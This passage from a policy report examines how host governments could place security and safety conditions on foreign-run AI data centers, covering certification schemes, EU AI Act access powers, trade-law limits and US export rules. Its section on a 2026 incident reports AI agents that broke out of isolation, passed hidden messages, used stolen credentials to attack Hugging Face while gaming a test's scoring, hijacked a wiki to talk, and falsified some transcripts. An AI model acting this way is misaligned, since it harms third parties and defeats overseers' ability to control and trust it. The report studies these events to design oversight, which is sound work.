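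A buyer who saw the word "certified" therefore could not tell whether a company met every requirement or had only promised to. The undertakings let officials adapt a general scheme to a particular company, as a mitigation agreement would, but they also had the secrecy that makes CFIUS agreements hard to judge. Australia also does not name companies that fail.

The site's later history shows how much weight the framework gives to ownership. DigiCo, an Australian investment trust, now owns the former Global Switch building, and the government has certified part of it at the Strategic level.

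American hyperscalers were certified faster than many smaller companies. Brookes reports in *Cloud giants certified while others wait on sovereignty scheme* that Microsoft, Oracle, IBM and Google had followed Amazon in gaining certification by mid-2022, while dozens of other companies were still waiting. Applying the same requirements to every company may therefore still favour those that can afford large compliance departments.

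Australia is now rewriting the framework. The Department of Home Affairs' *Hosting Certification Framework Invitation to Consultation* (2025) proposed periodic audits, better incident reporting and penalties that increase with the seriousness of a breach. These would fill gaps in the existing scheme, which relies heavily on companies' self-reporting. In November 2025 the department stopped registering new applicants until the reform is finished. In April 2026 it opened a six-week consultation on a revised deed, but only to companies it had already certified (Gliddon, 2026, *Government to strengthen security and governance rules for cloud, data hosting platforms*), so a newcomer would have no say in the terms it might later have to sign.

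### British duties that don't depend on a contract

The UK relies more on regulation. It classed data centers as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, which brought them more government support but no new legal duties. In November 2025 the government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would impose such duties. MPs began debating it in January 2026.

As introduced, the bill covers data centers with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if a company runs the site only for itself. Operators would have to manage security risks and notify Ofcom, the communications regulator, within 24 hours of a serious incident, with a fuller report due within 72 hours. The most serious breaches could bring a fine of £17 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

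The bill would also let regulators extend the same law to suppliers they designate as critical, meaning companies whose failure could seriously disrupt an essential service. It would let ministers order regulated companies to act against certain threats to national security. Since January 2025, financial regulators have had related powers over technology suppliers that the Treasury designates as critical to the financial system.

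These duties would apply to a 300-megawatt AI site even if the British government bought nothing from it. But the bill is about the security and reliability of computer systems. The operator might well have to report a break-in in which thieves copied a model's weights, but probably would not have to report a model on the site behaving dangerously while every system ran normally.

### What a certificate says about AI

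None of the three certification schemes appears to cover what a data center's chips are training, how a developer protects its weights or what the hosted models can do. The Australian guide for applicants lists 16 categories of requirements, none of them about AI models. Some of the ordinary rules, such as staff vetting and controlled doors, would still make weights harder to steal. But the data protection rules exist for government data, which doesn't include a developer's weights.

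The Japanese and Korean schemes already cover some AI services. In June 2026 the American software company ServiceNow announced that ISMAP had registered some of its generative AI functions, according to Washinmura's *Now Assist and Other AI Capabilities Registered in ISMAP Cloud Service List* (2026). *KT, CSAP 인증 늘렸다…이통3사, 공공 AI 클라우드 경쟁 '본격화'* (안, 2026) reports that Korean phone companies have sought CSAP certificates for clouds built on AI chips. KT Cloud has middle-tier certificates for two tools that help customers build AI services, according to Digital Today's *KT Cloud wins CSAP certification for AI Foundry public products*. A certificate gives an agency some assurance that outsiders cannot read its queries, but none that the model will refuse to help a user design a weapon.

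Korea is better placed than most countries to check both cloud security and AI safety, because its intelligence service will handle both. The service set up an AI security centre in February 2025 and plans to extend its safety evaluations from language models to AI agents, according to *국정원 추진 9대 사이버보안 정책...AI방어팀 세계 첫 구축* (방, 2026). It will also be in charge of verifying public clouds from 2027. It could add an AI evaluation to that check, but the reform plans announced so far do not include one. Officials have also yet to decide how strictly to separate public bodies' AI chips from those of private customers.

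Certification may also be too slow for safety conditions. Korea announced its reform in April 2026 and will not fully apply it until the second half of 2027. Frontier developers may release several generations of models in that time. A scheme could keep up better if its published rules set lasting duties, such as sending the government safety test results before each new model runs on the site, and let a technical body choose the tests and update them every few months.

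### When the customers are abroad

As with SecNumCloud, a company that does not need government contracts can ignore these schemes. Suppose the American company's 300-megawatt site earns $3 billion a year, almost all of it from users in other countries and only $15 million from the host state's public bodies. Removal from the list would cost the company half a percent of the site's revenue. If certification required it to delay a profitable model by a month, it could give up the public contracts and keep the site running.

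Hyperscalers have more to lose, as Amazon's Australian contract shows, but a frontier developer that rents their chips may have no public contracts in the country. Governments can make certificates more attractive by attaching other benefits to them. Australia, for example, already exempts companies certified as Strategic from setting up a separate risk management programme under its critical infrastructure law. But a company that exports nearly everything it produces would probably still not accept costly safety conditions in return for less paperwork.

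A host state could instead make meeting the published criteria a condition of getting something the company needs. In the earlier example, the energy minister could require certification before any AI site above 100 megawatts connects to the grid. Every developer would know the terms in advance. The minister could still negotiate individual undertakings where a company posed an unusual risk, as Australia does, and could publish these undertakings unless they revealed security weaknesses.

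## Conditions against espionage and conditions against dangerous AI

The regimes described so far consist mostly of security conditions, which are duties meant to prevent espionage, sabotage or foreign control. Safety conditions are duties meant to prevent harm from what an AI model can do or be used for, whoever owns it. One measure can serve both purposes. If the company at the 300-megawatt site has to log everyone who starts a training run, inspectors could use the log to look for a spy or to trace a dangerous experiment.

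If the company's owners and staff were completely loyal and nobody could break in, conditions against espionage, such as vetting the night guards, would be pointless. Conditions against dangerous AI would still be needed, because it would matter just as much whether the model helps users make nerve agents.

American developers have used similar categories since July 2023, when seven companies made voluntary promises to the White House. According to Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* (2023), "safety" covered internal and external testing, while "security" covered cyber defences and protection against insider threats.

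### Five differences

| | Security condition | Safety condition |
|---|---|---|
| Source of harm | A hostile owner, government, insider or intruder | The model's own behaviour, or what people do with it |
| What inspectors examine | Code, access and staff | The model's behaviour and its safeguards |
| What counts as a pass | The company has closed the known routes for spying and sabotage | The remaining risk is below a level the government accepts |
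| Does a new owner cure the problem? | Often, if the old owner was the threat | No |
| Does the company share the inspector's aim? | Usually, unless the company itself is the suspect | Partly, but testing can delay a profitable release |

Inspections for espionage and for dangerous AI cannot prove that nothing is wrong, as the UK's Huawei centre found with code. But some security questions have a definite answer, such as whether a binary matches its source code. Tests of a model's behaviour are less conclusive, because a model may behave well in thousands of trials and badly in the next one. The result also depends on which version the inspectors test. After OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked the computers around it during a hacking test. Adding ChatGPT's instructions and software could cut the rate more than a hundredfold.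 An inspector who tested only ChatGPT would therefore learn little about the version that researchers run inside the company.

A sale removed much of Washington's objection to TikTok, but selling OpenAI to another company would not change its models' weights. A more careful owner might add safeguards, but the sale alone would not make the models safer.

Safety inspectors can usually expect more help from the company than Newman expected from ByteDance. A frontier developer does not want its model to help terrorists, and its own staff may be the best people to find out whether it would. But the developer also wants to release the model before its rivals do. Inspectors therefore need their own tests most where a bad result would cost the company money.

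### Stolen weights and hostile customers

Protecting model weights from theft requires safety tests as well as inspections of locks, networks and staff. A government needs the test results to decide how strong the security should be, because the damage from a theft depends on what the stolen model can do, and a thief with the weights can train away many of its safeguards. The *Safety Security Framework*, a sample policy from METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, sets higher security requirements for models that pose greater risks.

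The two kinds of duty can also conflict. An outside evaluator may need deep access to a model to test it properly, but every extra person or computer with that access gives a thief another target. *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, therefore treats evaluators' access as a security question too.

A safety condition fits best when the danger is that a model will help attackers. Suppose a criminal gang rents access to a model on the 300-megawatt site and uses it to break into a hospital's computers. Replacing the developer's owners would not help, because they are not hostile. Under a safety condition, inspectors would pose as attackers, ask the model for help and see whether its safeguards stopped them. If the customer were a foreign intelligence service, the host state would also want a security condition, such as a duty to verify large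 customers' identities and report suspicious accounts.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It ran them as agents, programs that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves, and meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of the agents found a way to exchange messages. Around 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

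Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they looked for ways to cheat. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, whereas according to OpenAI they were trying to find the answers.

Both kinds of duty apply here. The agents got past OpenAI's controls, used other people's login details and reached Hugging Face's working systems. A security condition would cover all of these actions, but no spy or hostile owner had told the agents to take them. OpenAI therefore drew separate lessons for security and for alignment, which means making models do what their developers intend.

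The weeks before the attack suggest why security measures alone were not enough. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity. OpenAI's responders traced it to agents passing messages through an internal system during a hacking test, and advised that the test could continue. On 5 July they found that agents had taken control of that system. They shut it down and added new protections over the next day, and testing resumed on 7 July. A day later, agents found another way to communicate. OpenAI admits that the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood how significant the messages were. The responders had fixed a technical weakness, but the models still behaved in the way that had led them to exploit it.

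These dates also show that the wording of a reporting duty can determine whether a company meets it. The invented agreement for the 300-megawatt site gives the company three days to report a break-in or serious misbehaviour by a model. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI received further alerts on 19 July, contacted Hugging Face the next day and told the public on 21 July. It would have met a three-day deadline that ran from 19 July, but would have been three weeks late if the agents' messages on 27 June already counted as serious misbehaviour.

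Safety inspectors may also have to check whether a model has tampered with the evidence. METR found small falsified passages in roughly 7 percent of the agent transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says none of the tampering attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see.

### What developers already accept

Frontier developers already let outsiders examine their models, but usually on terms they can refuse next time.

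| Who checks | Access | By what right | Can the company withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Models for testing, sometimes before release | Voluntary agreement | Yes |
| US government testers | Models for testing, up to 30 days before release | Voluntary agreements and framework | Yes |
| EU AI Office | What the evaluation requires, which can include weights and source code | EU law | Not without risking a fine |
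| Auditors under the White House Accord | Not defined in the published commitments | A voluntary promise to the White House | Yes |
| METR, after the Hugging Face incident | Six days on site and more than a thousand transcripts | OpenAI's invitation | Yes |

The British institute has tested models from several leading developers. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. In May 2026 the department announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). The 30-day period comes from a framework that the White House reviewed with four developers in August (Goryachev, *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, 2026).

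A new government can also repeal a legal duty. President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 reporting order on his first day back in office, according to CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster. A host state that relied on American test results would have no say in whether the tests continued.

### The EU's right of access

The EU has much firmer rights, under a single law that imposes both safety and security duties. *Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, whose failures could do widespread damage. Their developers must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure from attack.

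According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, its AI Office can evaluate a model if the developer's information is not enough to judge compliance, or if the office needs to investigate a systemic risk. For these evaluations, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to ask for the weights, the source code, access to the computers that host the model and all the access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would show what the evaluators did. If it appoints outside experts, it must consider any contracts they have had with the developer or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months.

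A developer that refuses access risks a fine. The European Commission's *Article 93* also lets the Commission request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In urgent cases, the Commission can block a model's release before opening formal proceedings.

These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, so there is little evidence of how well they work. The European Commission prefers to start with technical discussions and use its powers if the discussions fail. Later in August, it sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026).

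In an early case, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and used it to exchange messages, writing about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI later filed an incident report. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* explains that the EU's code of practice gives companies five days to report a cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm. There is no obvious deadline for reporting a model that misbehaves without causing measurable damage.

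The other gap is unreleased models. Developers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, but the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before they reach the market. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was an internal one that OpenAI never intended to release. A compute condition could cover such a model because the host state's leverage comes from the site where the model runs, even if the developer never sells it there.

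The optional code of practice also asks developers to bring in independent evaluators. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), developers can skip this if the model is about as safe as one already proven safe, or if they cannot find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. Evaluators should get "appropriate" access, a term the code does not define. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time. The Commission's July rules define access in more detail, but only for its own evaluations.

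### Auditors by promise and by invitation

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary promises about internal controls, audits and board oversight. The vice president presented it as a way to work with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

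The companies have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. They are to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by then. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The published commitments also don't specify what the auditors may see or who will read their findings. The White House is considering whether to make the Accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Until it does, the audits will be much weaker than those in the Amitié cable letter, which let officials reject an auditor and approve the scope of the audit.

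METR's investigation is a better guide to what an outsider can achieve by invitation. OpenAI first planned to host METR's three investigators for two days, then invited them back twice when they needed more data. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It praised the company's openness and said OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

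OpenAI still decided what the investigators could examine. It excluded earlier incidents during training and the later attack on its own computers, and it could redact anything that was not already public. METR also admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some decisions about editing and redaction. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* suggested that the law should compel companies to accept investigations of serious incidents, with access modeled on that of the NTSB, the American agency that investigates air crashes. A host state could write a right to investigate into a site's permit, so that investigators would not have to worry about being invited back.

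### The case for calling safety a security matter

A government that wants safety conditions soon may be tempted to impose them under its national security laws, because a new law on AI safety could take years to pass. Laws in many countries already let ministers block foreign investments or attach terms to them, and courts often defer to the government on security, as the D.C. Circuit did over TikTok.

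Calling dangerous AI a national security matter can also be accurate. AI agents that break into another company's systems without human orders threaten a country's security even if no foreign government controls them, and OpenAI expects attackers to use groups of agents deliberately. The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The Director of National Intelligence chairs the American task force that oversees the Accord, so Washington could hardly call it absurd for an ally to treat dangerous models as a security matter.

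Trade law gives governments another reason. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules on services let a country take some measures that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, but a country using the exception for protecting life and health must show that its measure is necessary. The security exception covers only certain situations, such as war or another emergency in international relations, and a WTO panel ruled in 2019 that it could review whether such an emergency existed. Some bilateral agreements are more generous, such as the trade agreement between the United States and Korea, under which a tribunal must accept the security exception if a government invokes it.

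Secrecy also has advantages. A report on how testers got past a model's safeguards could help criminals do the same, and a developer will probably share more with officials who can keep the information confidential.

### The case against

A government that calls every AI risk a security threat may not be believed when it finds an actual security threat. Suppose the minister uses national security powers to make the company test whether its chatbot encourages teenagers to harm themselves. The danger is serious, but the company's lawyers would ask what it has to do with national security. If the minister later found evidence of a spy at the site, the company and its government might suspect another pretext.

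The security label can also exclude some harms from testing. When the British government renamed its institute, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Officials who must justify every test on security grounds will probably drop the tests that are hardest to justify, even if the harms those tests cover matter greatly to the public.

Secret findings are hard to check or learn from. Other host states could not use them, and the public would not know whether a minister had ignored a bad result. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that smaller AI companies are unhappy that they cannot see the American rules for frontier models. The Huawei Oversight Board published its main findings and its level of assurance every year, but not the details an attacker would need to exploit the flaws. A government could report on AI models in the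 same way.

Security agencies may also lack the right expertise. They know how to vet staff and trace intruders, and they understand hacking better than most AI researchers. But OpenAI's responders, who presumably knew far more about AI than most intelligence officers, treated the agents' first messages mainly as a network problem. Even METR's specialists had so many long transcripts to examine that they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they described as often unreliable.

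The security label is justified for duties to protect weights and report break-ins, and probably for tests of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks. For other safety duties, the objections outweigh the convenience of using an existing law. A host state could instead put those duties in an operating licence or a separate AI law, have model specialists check compliance, and publish the results without any instructions attackers could use.

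## Using rules made for adversaries on allied American companies

Whichever law a host state uses, an American developer could object that the best-known models for conditions on foreign AI compute come from dealings with Huawei and ByteDance, companies that Western governments feared would serve the Chinese government. The US government, often the host's most important ally, could object too. These objections are strong against only some of the conditions.

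### Danger without a hostile owner

An AI model can do the same damage to the host state, including its hospitals, whether its developer is American or Chinese. The agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to an American company. Friendly companies also break ordinary security promises. T-Mobile and Marlink both failed to give officials information they had agreed to report, though nobody publicly accused either company of disloyalty.

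The company could reply that an ally has no hostile intent. Washington rejected Project Texas largely because Chinese law could force ByteDance to help Beijing in secret, and few people think the United States would use a data center to sabotage Japan. This is a good argument against limiting ownership or separating the local subsidiary from its parent, unless the host government is worried about American demands for data under the CLOUD Act. It doesn't weaken the case for requiring the company to test models or report accidents. Inspection should also take less work, since inspectors who don't expect forged records can check a sample of them.

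### Terms that American companies accept at home

American companies already accept their own government's requirements for audits, site visits and incident reports, as Microsoft did for the Amitié cable. They may still resent similar requirements abroad if the rules remind investors of Huawei.

Governments resent such comparisons as well. In November 2026 an American export rule named Singapore among five countries with a high risk of chip smuggling. Singapore's government answered that it was a "trusted international business hub" (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). The rule also named Thailand, an American treaty ally, so a host state could point out that Washington imposes distrustful terms on friendly countries when it sees a risk. Brookings warns American policymakers that even close allies may have legal powers to make a data center disclose data or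 change how it operates.

A host country can avoid most of the insult to American companies by applying the same rules to every large AI site, including those of its own companies, as Australia does for hosting. The rules need not name any country.

### Risks a host cannot see from outside

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data center facilities in the Middle East. According to Brookings, Iran's state media said the site in Bahrain was a target because it supported American military and intelligence operations. A government that doesn't know what runs in a building cannot judge whether an enemy might attack it or how well to defend it. American regulators cannot fully supervise the site for the host because they lack jurisdiction overseas, as Lawfare points out.

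Dependence on the United States is a more serious objection. Japan hosts more than 50,000 American military personnel and did about $320 billion of trade with the United States in 2024, according to BSA. Like most middle powers, it also relies on American companies for advanced chips. A Japanese minister might reasonably decide that a quarrel over one data center was not worth risking any of this.

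But dependence is a reason to choose conditions carefully, and allies do negotiate detailed terms with each other. American bases in Japan operate under a 1960 agreement that settles, among other things, which country can try an American soldier for a crime, and neither government treats having written terms as an accusation.

### What a middle power can credibly refuse

Huawei and TikTok wanted to keep large markets and had reason to fear being banned from them. Huawei supplied most of Britain's big phone networks, and TikTok had about 170 million American users. The British and American governments could tolerate a ban because British operators could buy from Ericsson or Nokia and Americans could watch videos on other apps. The US government also favoured tough measures in both cases, but it would probably support an American developer facing demands from a middle power.

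A host state can withhold less from a company whose data center mostly serves users abroad. If the minister refused the 300-megawatt site in the earlier example, the company would lose a location but keep its customers, even those in the host state, who could use the model from servers elsewhere. The threat to refuse the site would be easier to believe because no local hospital would lose a service, but the company would have less reason to fear it.

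How much the company would mind the conditions depends on how soon it could build elsewhere. Suppose the site would earn $3 billion a year and the minister's conditions would cost $40 million a year. If the next-best country would take a year longer to connect a site, leaving would delay $3 billion in revenue, 75 times the annual cost of the conditions. If another country could connect one just as soon, the $40 million a year might be reason enough to leave.

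The objection that companies can build elsewhere is therefore strong when a country offers an ordinary site, but much weaker when it has spare power ready to use. In their Carnegie study of compute partnerships, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy expect the biggest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, and companies spending at that rate want sites quickly.

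Several host countries could also ask for the same terms, so that a company would gain nothing by moving between them. The Carnegie Endowment proposes that democracies fast-track each other's infrastructure investments and adopt common reporting standards. If allies offered the fast track only to companies that met the standards, companies would benefit from accepting the conditions.

A middle power can credibly threaten to refuse permission for a new building or an expansion, or to withhold a public contract. A threat to ban a model that its own businesses depend on would hardly be credible, because the alternatives might be worse or Chinese.

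### Trade clauses on source code

Some host states have promised Washington not to make certain demands, most clearly in Article 17 of the *Agreement Between Japan and the United States of America Concerning Digital Trade* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2019). Neither country may demand source code owned by a company from the other, or an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using the software in its territory. *U.S.-Japan digital trade agreement includes language mirroring USMCA provisions* (Inside U.S. Trade) notes that the text largely follows USMCA, the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada. CPTPP, a trade pact whose members include Japan, Canada, Australia and the UK, has a narrower clause.

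| | US–Japan agreement | USMCA | CPTPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| What governments may not demand | Source code and the algorithms expressed in it | The same | Source code |
| Software covered | All | All | Mass-market software, except software used for critical infrastructure |
| Room for regulators | They can require code for a specific investigation or inspection, with safeguards against leaks | The same | No general exception, but commercial contracts may include terms on code |
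| Security exception | Measures the government considers necessary for its essential security | The same | The same |
| Who settles disputes | No panel | A panel | A panel, but the United States is not a member |

These clauses would have forbidden Japan to treat an American company as Britain treated Huawei, unless Japan relied on an exception. The American government itself wanted Oracle to be able to inspect all of TikTok's code, and later rejected Project Texas as insufficient.

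Suppose Japan refused to connect a large AI site to the grid until the developer had deposited all its training code with a ministry. Officials could argue that the clause does not rule this out, because it does not mention conditions for electricity. The developer would answer that it needed the electricity to use its software in Japan, and it would probably have the better argument. The exception for regulators would not help the officials much, because it covers specific investigations and inspections, while the ministry would be collecting all the code in advance.

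A duty to hand over relevant code after a serious incident would fit that exception much better. The ministry would have a particular event to investigate, and it would have to protect the code from disclosure.

A duty to let officials test the model would probably fall outside the clause, because testers can send a model questions without reading its code. It is less clear whether a government could demand the weights. The agreement defines an algorithm as "a defined sequence of steps, taken to solve a problem or obtain a result". Weights are numbers produced by training rather than written as source code, so the clause probably does not protect them. A company could still argue that they are the most valuable part of its software and that the clause exists to protect such secrets.

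The ban on demanding source code may do little to limit a host state's safety conditions. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) observes that code alone often reveals little about an AI system, which people can assess only in use. The ban is a bigger obstacle to security conditions such as binary equivalence, which requires inspectors to have the source code of every version.

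### Other clauses and the exceptions

Other articles of the US–Japan agreement could affect a compute condition too:

- Japan may not treat American digital products less favourably than similar ones from elsewhere, so a condition should apply to every developer.
- It may not make a company use local servers as the price of doing business. A duty to keep training logs in Japan might break this rule, while a duty to hand them over on request probably would not.
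- It may restrict transfers of information abroad only as far as a legitimate public aim requires, which would limit any rule against moving weights out of the country.
- The agreement does not cover government procurement, so Japan can attach stricter terms to its own cloud contracts.

Under a related rule, neither government may demand proprietary information about cryptography as a condition for selling or using a product, according to JD Supra's *U.S.-Japan Digital Trade Agreement and U.S.-Japan Trade Agreement Finalized*. Inspectors who wanted to know exactly how a security chip protects a model's weights might therefore have to rely on the maker's tests.

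If a condition breaks one of these rules, the host can invoke an exception. All three agreements have a security exception that is broader than the one in the WTO's services rules, because it is not limited to war or a similar emergency. A government could plausibly use it to justify requirements to protect model weights or to test whether a model can attack power stations. For other safety requirements, the US–Japan agreement incorporates the WTO's general exceptions, including the one for protecting life and health, but Japan would have to show that its measure was necessary.

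Canada's position under USMCA is similar, except that a panel could rule on the dispute. CPTPP would be much less of a problem for a country hosting an American developer, because Washington could not bring a case under it and a frontier model that the developer uses only internally is not mass-market software. The UK has also classed data centers as critical national infrastructure, so the clause might not cover software that runs them.

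The UK, Korea and Australia have no trade agreement with the United States that contains a source-code clause like Japan's. Korea did promise in November 2025 not to discriminate against American companies in its digital rules.

### The newer American trade deals

Since 2025 the Trump administration has negotiated "agreements on reciprocal trade" with Malaysia, Indonesia, Cambodia, Taiwan and other partners. *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, compares ten of them. All ten forbid discrimination against American digital services. The Malaysian agreement also forbids Malaysia from demanding source code or other proprietary knowledge from American companies as a condition of doing business. The agreements take effect only after both sides complete their domestic procedures.

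A condition that applied equally to all large AI sites would have a good chance of passing a discrimination test. An American company might object that only American companies build sites that large, so the size threshold was aimed at them. The host state could best answer this by basing the threshold on technical grounds, such as the computing power that a frontier training run needs.

Enforcement would favour Washington. Most of the ten agreements let a government that suspects a breach act under its own law, normally after consultations. They also leave both sides free to impose tariffs for reasons such as economic or national security. The agreement with Bangladesh is the most explicit. If consultations fail, the United States can bring back the tariff it announced for Bangladesh in April 2025, on some or all of the country's exports. A host could therefore have a sound legal case for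 its condition and still face American tariffs because of it.

### Tariffs as an answer to digital rules

The Trump administration has often threatened such retaliation. In June 2025 the president broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax, and Canada dropped the tax within days. That August he threatened to impose new tariffs and chip export limits on countries whose digital taxes or rules discriminated against American companies. The export limits would especially harm a country that wanted to host AI compute. In 2026 he threatened a 100 percent tariff on imports from EU countries that planned new digital services taxes, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*.

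Korea is under pressure over ordinary regulation as well. The US Trade Representative is considering formal investigations of digital rules in Korea, the EU and Australia, according to a Politico report cited by 정 (2026) in *美 추가 관세 발표 임박⋯韓 '15% 상한' 지켜질까*. Eighteen Republican members of Congress claimed that Korea's rules could cost the American economy up to $525 billion over ten years. American business groups complained separately about three Korean bills, on online platforms, telecoms and delivery fees.

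These investigations would use Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the United States impose tariffs in response to foreign practices it considers unfair. USTR (2026) used it on 25 November against 14 economies over excess manufacturing capacity. The Korea Times' *US proposes tariffs over excess production, retains 15% cap* (2026) reported that the proposed tariffs would not take effect before a hearing on 25 January. Korea, Japan, Taiwan, Switzerland and the EU would face a 15 percent tariff cap. The case shows that an alliance does not protect a country from Section 301, although it does not involve AI.

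None of these threats targeted a safety condition on a data center. A duty to report incidents should provoke less anger than a digital tax, because it raises no money from American companies and resembles what the White House has asked of them. The EU's new powers over AI models took effect in August 2026 despite American pressure on its other digital rules, though a middle power acting alone would have much less economic weight than the EU.

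### Washington's own terms for sites abroad

The United States attaches conditions to foreign data centers through chip export controls. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) describes the bargain as access to controlled technology in return for upholding American security guardrails.

Transformer reports that in 2024 Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion in G42, an Abu Dhabi company that is building data centers as part of the deal. The companies gave the American and Emirati governments binding assurances about security and the responsible use of AI. G42 promised to remove Chinese equipment from its systems, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined its board. Smith told Reuters that Microsoft could seek penalties through arbitration in London if G42 broke its promises. The American government relied on an American company to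 supervise a foreign one, much as it would have relied on Oracle to supervise TikTok.

Later that year the Commerce Department created the programme that eases chip exports to approved data centers abroad. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded* says that four departments must approve each operator. The host government must also assure Washington that the technology will be "safe and secure", according to Export Compliance Daily (2024).

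The newest terms are in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an export rule that took effect on 19 November. The Commerce Department issued it, though the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it. Officials had held since 2009 that renting out computing power over the internet was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could therefore rent them in Malaysia.

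The rule narrows that gap. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data center abroad if it knows the site will provide a large amount of computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Sites that share work over a network count together toward the threshold. A data center that takes on such a customer later also needs a licence, and one that already served such customers before the rule must get a licence within 90 days to continue.

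Data centers must therefore find out who directly or indirectly owns their customers. Recommendation systems like those of online shops and social media are exempt.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the data center's customers are. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt from this requirement if the exporter meets reporting duties. In *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, Garekar (2026) warns that the crackdown could end Southeast Asia's data center boom. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip controls.

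### Adding a host's terms to Washington's

Many of the two governments' terms could be compatible. Both governments want to know who rents the chips, who enters the building and whether anyone has broken in. One customer check could serve both, and the company could send them the same incident report. The November rule also removed the export classification that the Biden administration had created for model weights, so a host government that required strong protection for weights would fill a gap.

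Other terms would also conflict with American export rules. A host state might want a local company to run the site, as S3NS runs Google's technology in France. In the five named countries, that company would need a licence for its chips, while an American operator would not. The rule makes it harder for those hosts to replace an American operator, which weakens their bargaining position. Inspectors could also have trouble getting technical details that American export law controls, because showing those details to a foreign official can count as an export.

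The two governments may also want different things from the same site. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) recommends safeguards on Gulf data centers to keep the Emirates and Saudi Arabia from overtaking the United States in computing power. A host has no reason to share that aim and may worry more that Washington will cut off its supply. BSA has proposed that Japan and the United States promise each other continuity of service, with advance notice and consultation. BSA's members sell these services and want to reassure customers, but such a promise would also be valuable to Japan.

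A host state can use Washington's demands to justify its own. If it has to vouch for a data center's security, or risks punishment for ignoring evasion of the export rules there, it can reasonably insist on seeing customer records and sending in inspectors. American officials would find it awkward to object. This argument does not cover testing what the models can do, because the rules do not require the host to give any assurance about that. The host would need to rely on its own leverage to get model tests.

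## Which terms would carry over to an AI compute agreement

Governments secured ten main kinds of term from foreign technology companies. The terms about buildings and staff would work at a frontier developer's data center with few changes, because it faces much the same risks from thieves and careless contractors as a cable station does. The terms about code and company control would need more revision.

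| Term | Does it carry over? | What would change |
|---|---|---|
| Site access | Yes | Inspectors also need the records of what the chips are running |
| Staff vetting | Mostly | It must cover administrators who log in from abroad |
| Incident reporting | Yes | Misbehaviour by models joins the list |
| Vendor approval | In changed form | The state approves operators and large tenants, not spare parts |
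| Resident security officer | Yes | A government inspector could work beside the company's officer |
| Third-party monitor | In changed form | The monitor needs people who can test models |
| Code inspection | Only for the software around the model | Tests of behaviour replace it |
| Proof that what runs is what was checked | In changed form | A hash of the model's weights replaces binary equivalence |
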